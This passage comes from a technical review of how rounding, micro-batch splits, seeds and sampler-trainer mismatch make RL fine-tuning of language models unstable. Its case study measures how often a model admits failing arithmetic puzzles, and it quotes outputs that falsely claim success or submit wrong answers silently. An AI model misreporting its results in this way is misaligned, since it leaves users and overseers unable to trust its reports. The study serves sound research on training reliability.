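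Shorter training on fixed data was much more repeatable. Chang and colleagues ran the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO twice on each pretrained model, changing only the order of the examples, which disturbs training far more than rounding does. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. After correction for sampling noise, the two versions' failure rates correlated at 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data.

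Other studies measure variation between seeds on different scales. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2026 paper on a variant of DPO, benchmark scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points across three seeds. However, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that the harmfulness score of one small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five supervised runs on the same data. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward objectives in on-policy training, with three seeds each. With a reward for accuracy, a behavioural measure called the dependence gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so its sign depended on the seed.

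These results fit the idea that on-policy training amplifies differences more than training on fixed data, but none compares the two with the same model and behaviour. Chang and colleagues' safety data also trained refusal directly, which may have made refusal more stable than a behaviour the objective does not cover.

### Admitting failure on arithmetic puzzles

Feng and colleagues study a behaviour that the reward ignores. In their main task, Countdown, the model is given four numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. A program can check any answer exactly. In one of their examples, the numbers are 3, 5, 18 and 19, the target is 10, and a correct answer is 5 × (3 − (19 − 18)).

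Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was first fine-tuned on 865 correct solutions and 135 failure reports. Each report consisted of a real, unsuccessful search for a solution, followed by a short admission that the search had failed. Reinforcement learning then ran for 300 steps with Dr. GRPO, sampling eight responses to each of four prompts per step. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and there was no KL penalty.

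The main measure, failure disclosure, is the share of failed responses that admit the failure, excluding responses that hit the length limit. One failed response in the paper ends with "No exact solution turned up in this search." Others end on a wrong answer without comment, or claim success. One states that 18 − 5 − 3 = 10, then submits 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which equals 15. A phrase detector counts admissions by looking for wording such as "unable to find" or "closest". The test uses 24 sampled responses to each of 20 puzzles, chosen because the starting model failed them and admitted it. The solve rate is the share of those 480 responses that are correct.

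The micro-batch experiment split the same total batch of 32 responses in six ways.

| Responses per micro-batch | Micro-batches per update | Failure disclosure | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.186 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.519 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.836 | 0.435 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.787 | 0.412 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.848 | 0.365 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.644 | 0.327 |

With about 290 failures per run, the sampling error in a disclosure rate is roughly 0.03. That could explain the difference between 0.836 and 0.848, but not the one between 0.186 and 0.848.

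### Ruling out a change of objective

The six runs have the same gradient in exact arithmetic because each response has the same weight under every split. With $m$ responses in a micro-batch, there are $32/m$ micro-batches. The program divides each micro-batch's loss by $1024m$, using Dr. GRPO's constant length of 1,024, and then by the number of micro-batches:

$$\frac{1}{1024\,m}\times\frac{m}{32}=\frac{1}{32\times1024}$$

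The micro-batch size cancels. The program also computes the advantages before splitting the batch, so a group of eight responses has the same mean reward even if it is split across micro-batches. Dropout was off, so it could not cause differences either.

As a check, Feng and colleagues compared one update computed from the same state under different splits. The two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.99982 and a relative difference of 0.019. These figures are consistent, since two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 1.9% of their length. Rounding could explain a difference of this size. In a first Adam step, where nearly every weight moves by the same amount, a cosine of 0.99982 would mean that only about one weight in 11,000 moved in the opposite direction. An error in weighting the responses would probably have caused a much larger difference. Repeating the comparison in FP32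 would be a stronger test.

Five repeats of one configuration, on two machines with B200 GPUs, reproduced the training records and test responses bit for bit. The differences in the table therefore come from the splits, not from uncontrolled randomness. The first batch of sampled responses was identical across splits, and the runs diverged only after the first update, as expected from the mechanism.

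Changing the GPU had a similar effect. With the same training set-up, disclosure was 0.787 on a B200 and 0.204 on an H200, at similar solve rates. Here the generated text differed between the two GPUs from the first step onward, because the GPU type affects rounding during sampling as well as in the update.

### Comparison with different random seeds

Another 20 runs used one configuration with different seeds, which changed the order of the prompts and the random numbers used in sampling. Disclosure ranged from 0.257 to 0.903, with a standard deviation of 0.185, and the solve rate ranged from 0.340 to 0.490, with a standard deviation of 0.047. For the six splits, the standard deviations were about 0.25 and 0.05, so changing only the rounding spread the runs about as widely as changing the seed. Six runs are too few to tell whether the difference between 0.25 and 0.185 is real.

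The table doesn't establish that micro-batches of one make a model less honest or that micro-batches of four to sixteen make it more honest. Feng and colleagues trained with each split only once, at one seed, and five of the six disclosure rates lie within the range of the 20 seeds. The sixth, 0.186, is only a little below it. With another seed, the order of the splits could be completely different. The bit-exact repeats don't help, because repeating the same run only returns the same number. The experiment shows that disclosure rates are sensitive to the split, but testing whether a particular split favours disclosure would require several seeds for each one.

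Some of the variation is in wording. With the paper's broadest detector, which counts many other ways of admitting failure, the standard deviation across the 20 seeds falls from 0.185 to 0.113. The choice of puzzles does not explain the variation, since disclosure still ranged from 0.12 to 0.88 on 80 puzzles that had not been selected for failure. False claims of success made up 9% to 28% of failures and wrong answers without comment made up zero to 51%, so the runs that admitted fewer failures did not all claim success instead.

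### Divergence late in training

The standard deviation of disclosure across the 20 seeds grew from 0.061 at step 15 to 0.100 at step 90, 0.139 at step 150 and 0.185 at step 300. The average changed little, from 0.677 in the starting model to 0.628 at the end. Ten runs finished above the starting model and ten below it.

The ranking of the runs by how often they disclosed was not stable between steps 150 and 300. The rank correlation was 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.56, whereas a simple random walk would give a correlation of about 0.7. This is evidence against the simplest account of how rounding differences grow, in which an early token flip decides the outcome and later updates only strengthen it.

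Feng and colleagues tested late divergence by saving the complete training state, including Adam's averages and the position in the data, and continuing from it ten times with different random numbers for sampling. From one state at step 150, the ten continuations ended with disclosure between 0.112 and 0.880. This was the widest range in eight tests, four of which tracked a neutral phrase instead of disclosure. The median standard deviation within a test was 0.10. Because the continuations varied the sampled responses and not the rounding, they show that different samples alone can make runs diverge, even after 150 steps of shared training.

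### Behaviours that training barely constrains

To test whether admissions of failure are unusually fragile, Feng and colleagues repeated the training with the phrase "Thanks for the question." They inserted it at random in half of the fine-tuning examples, so nothing in the prompt determined when to use it. The fine-tuned model produced it in 49% of responses. After reinforcement learning, the frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 seeds.

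In a second experiment, each prompt ended with "Marker: A" or "Marker: B", and the fine-tuning examples used the phrase only after A. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300, although the reward did not depend on the phrase in either experiment. Use of the same phrase can therefore be very unstable or almost perfectly stable, depending on how clearly the earlier fine-tuning determined when to use it.

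This agrees with the calculation for the polite phrase. When a model uses the phrase in half of its responses, most groups contain responses with and without it, and chance differences in reward raise or lower its frequency. When the marker determines whether the model uses the phrase, either all eight responses in a group contain it or none do, so this effect disappears.

The stability of a trained behaviour seems to depend on its wording as well as on how strongly training constrains it. Feng and colleagues also trained models to end failed attempts with an irrelevant sentence. Although the two sentences they used had the same role in training, one about a copper kettle appeared in 59% to 94% of cases across 20 runs, while "Roses are red, violets are blue" appeared in 10% to 91%.

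Another possible explanation is that the reward discourages admissions of failure. They occur only in failed responses, which have negative advantages whenever another response in the group succeeds, so training lowers the probability of the admission along with the rest of the text. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, exempting the admission from this penalty raised disclosure by 0.19 on average. Larger tests with 15 and 20 pairs did not establish an effect on the average or the spread. Removing the penalty from the whole of each failed response did not reduce the spread either.

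### A penalty that reduces the variation

Disclosure became more consistent when Feng and colleagues penalized drift from the starting model. They added the K3 estimate of the KL penalty to the loss, with $\beta=0.04$, only for tokens of wrong answers in a valid format. Across 20 matched pairs of runs, the standard deviation of disclosure fell from 0.189 to 0.089. (The 0.189 differs from the earlier 0.185 because it comes from new test responses by the same 20 models.) Average disclosure rose slightly, from 0.626 to 0.684.

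The penalty lowered the solve rate by 6 percentage points. It also slowed learning, which explains part of the reduction in spread between runs, because the unpenalized runs were more alike earlier in training. The unpenalized runs had a standard deviation of 0.139 at step 150, when their average solve rate was closest to that of the finished penalized runs. The finished penalized runs' standard deviation was 36% lower than that. Applying the penalty to every response gave a standard deviation of 0.069 but lowered the solve rate by 8 percentage points.

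Penalizing only the tokens around the point where a report could begin had no detectable effect on the variation. Penalizing only the failed reasoning before that point reduced the variation about as much as the full penalty did, and lowered accuracy by a similar amount. The stabilizing effect therefore seems to come from keeping the whole attempt close to the starting model, which may be why the penalty interferes with learning the task.

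The penalty affected the solve rate differently in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over 19 pairs, the standard deviation fell from 0.281 to 0.090, while the solve rate rose by 7 points. This result covers only one model and one task, so it doesn't show that the penalty is harmless for larger models in general.

### Other models and training methods

The table gives the ranges that Feng and colleagues found across seeds in their larger tests, all with the same configuration within each row.

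| Model and task | Runs | Failure disclosure | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 0.257–0.903 | 0.340–0.490 |
| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.072–0.903 | 0.375–0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path through a grid | 20 | 0.000–0.986 | 0.460–0.610 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.000–0.770 | 0.150–0.561 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Countdown | 8 | 0.056–0.628 | 0.302–0.619 |
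| Qwen2.5-1.5B with PPO, Countdown | 8 | 0.673–0.814 | 0.227–0.263 |

As in the main result, disclosure varies much more than solve rate with OLMo and on the shortest-path task. The contrast is weaker in the 7B and 32B models because their solve rates vary more, though their disclosure also varies widely. The 32B model was not fine-tuned on failure reports and reported failures because the prompt instructed it to, so the effect doesn't require a behaviour that fine-tuning recently introduced.

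Disclosure varied much less under PPO, with a standard deviation of 0.047. This doesn't establish that PPO is more stable than GRPO, because the PPO models solved fewer puzzles, and runs that have learned less may have had less chance to diverge.

Some other models did not show a wide spread, but Feng and colleagues trained each only three times. The spread was 0.194 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.076 for a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. If these figures are the gaps between the highest and lowest runs, and runs are normally distributed with the main experiment's standard deviation, a gap as small as Llama's would occur in about a quarter of sets of three runs, and one as small as the distilled Qwen's in about one in twenty. The Llama result is therefore compatible with the same instability, but the distilled model is probably more stable. Phi-4 reversed the main pattern, with disclosure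 staying high in all three runs while its solve rate varied considerably.

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave disclosure rates of 0.125, 0.533, 0.874 and 0.933 in four configurations. These differences resemble the micro-batch result on a larger scale, but the configurations also differed in hardware and number of GPUs, and the training added a penalty for long responses. Without evidence that all four would have the same gradient in exact arithmetic, we can't tell whether the differences came from rounding or from a change in the objective.

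Timing may also explain some of the differences. When Feng and colleagues continued three of the 1.5B Qwen runs to step 600, disclosure fell to 0.039, 0 and 0, which suggests that some runs lose the behaviour sooner than others. Disclosure in five 7B runs still ranged from 0 to 0.918 at step 600, so longer training does not always remove the differences.

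## Why the sampler and the trainer disagree about probabilities

Feng and colleagues' runs differed in how they rounded numbers. Most reinforcement-learning systems have a similar difference within each run, because one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients. Even with the same weights, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

### Two programs for one model

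Generation and training suit different software. The sampler writes a response one token at a time, so it has to work on many responses at once and reuse their cached keys and values. The trainer already has the finished response, so it can process all the tokens in parallel, and it keeps the intermediate results for the backward pass. Common samplers are vLLM and SGLang. The trainer is often NVIDIA's Megatron or Hugging Face's Transformers library with FSDP, a PyTorch tool that spreads the weights over several GPUs.

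The two programs use different kernels. Ke and colleagues note that vLLM computes the query, key and value vectors in one combined matrix multiplication, while Hugging Face's code may use three. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that sharing kernels would not be enough to make the probabilities match. The sampler calls a kernel with one new token per response, while the trainer calls it with whole sequences, and this difference can change the order in which numbers are added.

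*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several sources of disagreement that have nothing to do with rounding. If the sampler excludes unlikely tokens before drawing but reports the original probabilities, those are not the probabilities it used to draw the token. If it passes on text instead of token IDs, the trainer may split the text into different tokens. These errors come from treating different things as equivalent, and correcting the code removes them.

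Many systems also let the sampler keep generating with old weights while the trainer moves on. Write $\mu$ for the sampler's distribution and $\pi$ for the trainer's, with the subscript "old" for the weights that generated the response. Li and colleagues split the total disagreement on a token exactly into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

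Copying the new weights to the sampler after every update removes the policy lag but leaves the numerical discrepancy.

The discrepancy is tiny for most tokens and large for a few. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* gives an example from Qwen3-8B, where vLLM began a sentence with "The problem states that there exist real numbers". vLLM and the trainer assigned nearly equal probabilities to most of these words. But where vLLM generated "that", the trainer assigned a 56% probability to a colon followed by a blank line. In a training run with a smaller model, the average difference in log-probability was small in every batch, but the largest difference was often near 1, so one program's probability for that token was about 2.7 times the other's.

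### The biased gradient

The policy gradient averages over responses from the policy that the trainer is updating. In practice the responses come from $\mu_\theta$, while the trainer differentiates $\pi_\theta$. Qi and colleagues write out the resulting gradient, which ignores the mismatch:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Subtracting the correct gradient gives the bias:

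$$g(x)-\nabla_\theta J(x)=\sum_y\big(\mu_\theta(y\mid x)-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

In exact arithmetic, $\mu_\theta$ and $\pi_\theta$ are equal and the bias is zero. Rounding makes them differ, so an update that looks on-policy (trained on the policy's own samples) is off-policy. Sampling more responses doesn't remove the bias, because the expected update itself is wrong.

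Even a small bias can accumulate. Take the earlier policy that chooses response $a$ with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and $b$ otherwise, and suppose that rounding makes the sampler choose $a$ with probability $\sigma(\theta+0.04)$. Both responses earn a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. But at $\theta=0$ the sampler produces $a$ 51% of the time, so the average gradient is $0.51\times0.5-0.49\times0.5=0.01$, and the update makes $a$ more likely. If the sampler never changed, training would stop once the trainer's probability reached 51%. But the sampler receives the new weights, which also raise its probability of $a$, so the gap remains after every update. Training continues until the policy almost always chooses $a$.

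Subtracting the mean reward would fix this example, but it doesn't fix the problem within longer responses. Marek and Ryabinin show why by looking at one position in a response. Let $s_v=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)$ for each possible next token $v$, and let $A$ be the advantage that the finished response receives. The expected update at that position is

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[A\,s]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\mu[A]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[s]}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_\mu(A,s)}_{\text{signal}},\qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu[s]=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

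Only the covariance depends on which token led to which reward. The drift is zero when the two distributions match. Otherwise it moves the trainer's distribution towards the sampler's where the expected advantage is positive and away from it where the expected advantage is negative. GRPO's advantages sum to zero over a group of responses, but the expected advantage at a given position need not be zero. It is positive for a half-finished solution that is going well and negative for one that already contains a mistake.

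An experiment with an artificially altered sampler supports this account. Marek and Ryabinin added small changes to the sampler's weights and trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown. When the sampler received new weights after every step, rewards of 0 and 1 gave the least stable training and group-centred rewards the most stable, as expected if the mean advantage drives the drift. When the sampler stayed fixed, only rewards of 0 and 1 were stable. The altered weights cause a much larger mismatch than ordinary rounding does. Marek and Ryabinin chose this because a milder mismatch takes more training steps to cause harm than they could run.

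The mismatch also affects what counts as an improvement. Users of the finished model normally get the sampler's distribution, not the trainer's. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, split the change in the sampler's expected reward from update $k$ to update $k+1$ into three terms:

$$J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\mu_k)=\big[J(\mu_{k+1})-J(\pi_{k+1})\big]+\big[J(\pi_{k+1})-J(\pi_k)\big]+\big[J(\pi_k)-J(\mu_k)\big]$$

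Ordinary training optimizes only the trainer's performance. If an update raises the trainer's accuracy from 60% to 62%, but the sampler goes from matching the trainer to scoring three points below it, the deployed model's accuracy falls from 60% to 59%.

### Training with an exact sampler

Reinforcement learning can collapse for many reasons, such as a poor learning rate or a flawed reward. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, the study of sampler-trainer disagreement in Qwen3-8B introduces VeXact, a sampler that matches the trainer's log-probabilities bit for bit. VeXact runs the same Hugging Face model code as the trainer, uses batch-invariant kernels, and never splits the attention sum.

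The cleanest test used REINFORCE, which makes one update per batch and has no policy ratio or clipping to obscure the effect. It compared samplers on Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model (every token passes through all of its weights), and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each model was trained on mathematics problems in two runs, one with vLLM as the sampler and one with VeXact. For both models, rewards and gradients became unstable in the vLLM run, while the VeXact run was much more stable.

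The table gives the rewards for the mixture-of-experts model. The vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then declined.

| Sampler | Training reward | Reward on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

This is strong evidence that numerical disagreement alone can ruin a run, since the reward, data and loss were the same. Chance variation between runs is a less likely explanation here than for Feng and colleagues' results, because the same contrast appeared in later GRPO experiments with three random seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model. But those experiments all used small dense models, so the exact figures for the mixture-of-experts model are less certain than the direction of the effect.

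### Recomputed and passed-on log-probabilities

GRPO and PPO need the probability of each token under the policy that sampled it, for the denominator of the policy ratio. A program can get this number in two ways. The trainer can recompute it with an extra forward pass before the first update, or the sampler can pass on the value it calculated while generating:

$$\rho_t^{\mathrm{recomputed}}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)},\qquad \rho_t^{\mathrm{passed}}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}=\rho_t^{\mathrm{recomputed}}\times\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}$$

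The two ratios are identical in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ even before the first update. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the trainer gives it 0.39. The recomputed ratio is then 0.39/0.39 = 1, and the passed-on ratio is 0.39/0.30 = 1.3.

The VeXact paper compared both versions in GRPO runs with Qwen3-1.7B, with four updates per batch. With the exact sampler, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed values, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With passed-on values, it declined to about 0.4 and stayed there, without comparably large spikes in the loss.

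**Recomputed values.** The recomputed ratio compares the trainer with itself, so it is always 1 at the first update, however much the sampler disagrees. Clipping limits how far the trainer moves but does nothing about the initial gap. To see the effect on later updates, the study calculated

$$C=-(\rho_t-1)\,A_t$$

for tokens that the clip left alone. This quantity has the same gradient as the usual loss, $-\rho_tA_t$, but is zero when the ratio is 1. With vLLM as the sampler, $C$ stayed near zero when the passed-on probability was in the denominator. With the recomputed probability in the denominator, it separated by the sign of the advantage, and the upward shift was larger for tokens with negative advantages. For such a token, a positive $C$ means a ratio above 1, so the token has become more likely than it was under the trainer's old policy, although the update should make it less likely.

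This is partly explained by an identity from the discussion of KL estimators, which states that a ratio averages exactly 1 over samples from the distribution in its denominator. The tokens came from the sampler, so the passed-on ratio must average 1 at each position, while the recomputed ratio can average more or less than 1. However, $C$ misses some bias under recomputation, because at the first update it is zero for every token even though the choice of tokens already biases the gradient.

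The version with **passed-on values** has the right denominator, but it still failed. One problem Liang and colleagues identify is that the ratio mixes the existing mismatch with the change made by training. In the example above, the ratio is 1.3 before the policy has changed, which is already over PPO's usual limit of 1.2. If the advantage is positive, the token contributes no gradient.

The VeXact paper gives a different explanation, which is that the optimizer improves the trainer's probabilities but some of these improvements do not carry over to the sampler. It tests this by training Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems for ten steps and recalculating the log-probabilities of past responses after each update. With the ordinary sampler, 17.3% of tokens became less likely despite a positive advantage or more likely despite a negative one, while no tokens did so with VeXact.

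The contrast is informative, but the figure of zero can't cover every token. If a correct and a wrong response to the same prompt begin with the same word, an update can't both raise that word's probability for the correct response and lower it for the wrong one. The count presumably handles such cases separately. Rounding noise in the sampler is a simpler possible explanation for the 17.3% than an optimizer that exploits numerical errors. One update changes most log-probabilities very little, and if the noise is larger than that change, it will reverse the apparent direction for some tokens. The experiment therefore confirms that the trainer's changes reach the sampler imperfectly, but not that this made the reward decline.

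### Where rounding happens

Ke and colleagues found that disagreement about a few intermediate values can decide whether a run collapses. They started with compilation, which merges several consecutive operations into one kernel. A merged kernel can keep its intermediate values in FP32 and round only the final output to BF16. Separate kernels round each intermediate value to BF16 when they write it to memory. If $f$ and $g$ are two consecutive operations and $\mathrm{rd}$ is rounding to BF16, the outputs are

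$$\mathrm{rd}\big(g(f(x))\big)\quad\text{(merged)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{rd}\big(g(\mathrm{rd}(f(x)))\big)\quad\text{(separate)}$$

For example, if $f(x)=1.0035$ and $g$ multiplies by 3, the merged kernel gives 3.0156, while the separate kernels round 1.0035 to 1 first and give 3. Both programs would appear in a log as using BF16.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with all four combinations of compiled and uncompiled execution.

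| | Trainer compiled | Trainer uncompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler compiled | stable | collapse |
| Sampler uncompiled | collapse | stable |

By default, vLLM compiles the sampler and Hugging Face's library leaves the trainer uncompiled, which is one of the combinations in which training collapsed. Turning off compilation in the sampler fixed the run even though it makes the sampler round more often, so agreement between the two programs mattered more than accuracy.

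By comparing the compiled and uncompiled code, Ke and colleagues found three regions of the network where compilation changes the rounding:

- the rotary-embedding path, which in some models also normalizes the queries and keys before rotating them
- SwiGLU, a step in the feed-forward block that passes one vector through a smooth function and multiplies it by another
- the residual addition, which adds a block's output to the model's running internal values, and the normalization that follows it

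They then made the uncompiled trainer keep FP32 values inside these regions, as the compiled sampler does, and changed nothing else. To measure the effect, they generated 512 responses per model with vLLM and recomputed the log-probabilities under each setting. The table gives the estimated per-token KL divergence from sampler to trainer, multiplied by 10,000.

| FP32 inside | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
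|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.54 | 7.45 | 3.76 |
| Rotary path | 5.10 | 7.19 | 3.42 |
| SwiGLU | 6.17 | 7.62 | 4.17 |
| Residual and normalization | 6.10 | 7.49 | 3.49 |
| All three | 4.87 | 6.77 | 3.29 |

Aligning all three regions removed only 9% to 25% of the divergence, and aligning SwiGLU alone increased it in two of the models. In GRPO runs on these three models and Qwen3-4B-Base, however, the default configuration collapsed every time, and aligning either all three regions or only the rotary path prevented the collapse. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rotary path accounts for 3.4% of the divergence, so the run stayed stable with nearly all of the divergence still present. The change added about 1% to 2% to the trainer's computing time.

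It's not clear why the rotary path matters so much. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places damage the updates more than errors in others. They also found that the values in the three regions are unevenly spread between neighbouring BF16 numbers, so their rounding errors need not average to zero. If drift causes the collapse, a consistent error would be more harmful than random noise. But the residual sums were the most unevenly spread, and aligning them reduced the divergence less than aligning the rotary path did in every model except possibly the largest, where the two were close.

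The training runs also didn't test SwiGLU or the residual addition alone, so aligning either one might have been enough as well. All four models belong to the Qwen family and were trained on mathematics. In another architecture, the important difference could be in a different component.

### Large errors on single tokens

The results for Qwen3-1.7B suggest that average divergence is a poor predictor of collapse, since a run with a value of 7.45 collapsed and one with 7.19 did not. An average doesn't distinguish random errors from errors of the same size that consistently push the policy in one direction.

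Some logged averages don't measure the mismatch. In the VeXact paper's run with recomputed values, the KL estimates stayed close to those of the exact sampler for the first 700 steps, while the reward fell by half. These estimates used the recomputed ratio, which contains no probability from the sampler, so they could not have shown the disagreement directly, though the paper presents this as a failure of KL estimates to detect the problem. A useful log needs to include the difference between the sampler's and the trainer's log-probabilities at the same weights.

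A serious error on one token can barely change even the right average. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report by Meituan's LongCat team on a model for text, images and audio, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 under the sampler and about 0.01 under the trainer. For the other tokens in the same response, the two probabilities differed by about 0.001 on average. In a batch of 500 responses with 1,000 tokens each, one such error would raise the average KL estimate by $\log(0.4/0.01)/500{,}000\approx0.000007$, which is 1% to 2% of the values Ke and colleagues measured.

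The effect on training can be much larger. The trainer would produce this token one fortieth as often as the sampler does, so an uncorrected gradient gives it forty times the weight it should have. The rest of the response also depends on this token. The LongCat team saw garbled text appear in responses during training on image questions. If such a response receives a positive advantage, the update makes the garbled tokens more likely, and later batches contain more of them. The number of responses with a severe single-token error rose along with the size of the gradients and the randomness of the policy, and the reward eventually fell. Because the first three rose together, the team's report does not establish that the token errors came first.

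Small errors also add up over long responses. Ke and colleagues summed the differences in log-probability over each response and found an average of 3.65 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This means that the sampler gave its own responses about 38 times the probability that the trainer gave them, in the geometric mean. For Qwen3-8B-Base the average was only 0.40, a factor of 1.5, mainly because its responses were about a fifth as long.

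Researchers disagree about whether the mismatch grows during training. Li and colleagues found the numerical discrepancy roughly constant, but their runs lasted 40 steps, short enough to avoid collapse. *Beyond Precision* (2026) describes the mismatch as an optimization failure that depends on gradient noise and on how the model changes, rather than a static numerical artefact. In Ke and colleagues' default runs, the divergence rose as training collapsed.

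Both views can be partly right, because a constant error in the logits can produce a growing mismatch in the probabilities. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a formula that separates the two. If the trainer gives a token probability $p$ and the sampler gives it $q$, then

$$\frac pq=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

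They found that the typical size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on how confident the model is. However, the same $\varepsilon$ moves the ratio further from 1 when the model is less confident. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the ratio is 1.002 for a token with $p=0.99$ and 1.11 for a token with $p=0.5$. A policy that becomes less certain during training therefore shows more mismatch even if its rounding errors stay the same size. In that case, rising divergence is partly a result of the collapse.

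### Expert routing

In mixture-of-experts models, routing can also turn a small rounding error into a large one. In each expert layer, a router scores sub-networks called experts and sends the token to those with the highest scores. Suppose a layer uses two experts per token. In the sampler, expert 2 scores 3.1, expert 7 scores 1.501 and expert 5 scores 1.500, so the token goes to experts 2 and 7. If rounding in the trainer swaps the last two scores, the token goes to experts 2 and 5. With softmax weights, about 17% of the layer's output then comes from a different expert, and the change is about as large for any rounding error that swaps the two scores, however small.

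*Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a training framework, points out that a flip also sends the gradient to an expert that did not contribute to the sampled token, while the expert that did contribute receives none. The effect is larger in models that use one expert per layer, because a flip there replaces the whole output.

In mixture-of-experts models, the sampler and the trainer often send the same token to different experts. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated responses to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang and recomputed them in Megatron. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The estimated KL divergence between the two engines was 0.0015 per token, compared with 0.00064 for the dense Qwen3-8B. Tokens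 whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the dense model.

When the trainer reused the sampler's routing decisions, the divergence fell to 0.00075. Routing flips therefore account for nearly nine tenths of the gap between the two models, though the models also differ in size and in other ways.

Yu and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion from an older mixture-of-experts model with 24 layers. The sampler and the trainer chose different experts in an average of 3.7 layers per token, and they agreed in every layer for only 8% of tokens. The table gives the share of logits that differed by more than 0.5 between the two.

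| | Logits that differed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.003% |
| Mixture of experts, same experts in all layers | 4.5% |
| Mixture of experts, different experts in some layer | 10.4% |

Large errors were far more common than in the dense model, even at tokens where the routing agreed. Yu and colleagues call routing a major amplifier of the disagreement, not its only source. But routing flips at earlier tokens can also affect the current token through attention, and almost every token had such flips in its context. Ma and colleagues' test fixed the routing for the entire sequence, which may be why it removed so much more of the disagreement.

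The LongCat anomalies can be compared with the same measurements. A token with probability 0.4 in one program and 0.01 in the other has an $\varepsilon$ with a magnitude of about 4.2. The largest magnitude among roughly 12 million tokens from the dense model was 2.1, while the mixture-of-experts model had values up to 19. LongCat-Next uses a mixture-of-experts backbone, but the team also ran reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen backbone, so routing is only a possible cause of the anomalies.

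Routing can also change between the trainer's own updates. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains why this is a problem for methods that weight each token separately. These methods approximate the objective for the whole response, and the approximation holds only while the current policy stays close to the one that sampled the tokens. If a small weight change sends a token to a different expert, the token's probability can change substantially. The policy ratio then compares two different sub-networks and no longer measures a small step.

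## Ways to correct or remove the training-inference mismatch

A training program can reweight the sampled tokens so that the expected gradient is correct, or use a more precise number format for the sampler and the trainer so that their outputs differ less. Engineers can also make the two programs compute the same values, bit for bit in some systems. A smaller learning rate limits how far a wrong gradient can move the policy, but it doesn't correct the gradient or reduce the mismatch.

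### Importance weights

Most corrections use importance sampling, which multiplies a token's gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. The product of these ratios is the weight of the whole response:

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t)},\qquad W=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}w_t$$

A token that the sampler produces too often gets a weight below 1. The LongCat team's token has a probability of 0.4 in the sampler and 0.01 in the trainer, so its weight is 0.025, which cancels the effect of sampling it 40 times too often.

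Multiplying each response's gradient by $W$ gives the same expected gradient as sampling from the trainer's policy. Token weights correct the mismatch in each token's probability given the text before it, but not the mismatch in the probability of that text.

Exact weights can be very large, which makes the gradient noisy, so most programs limit them at a constant $C$, usually 2 or 3.

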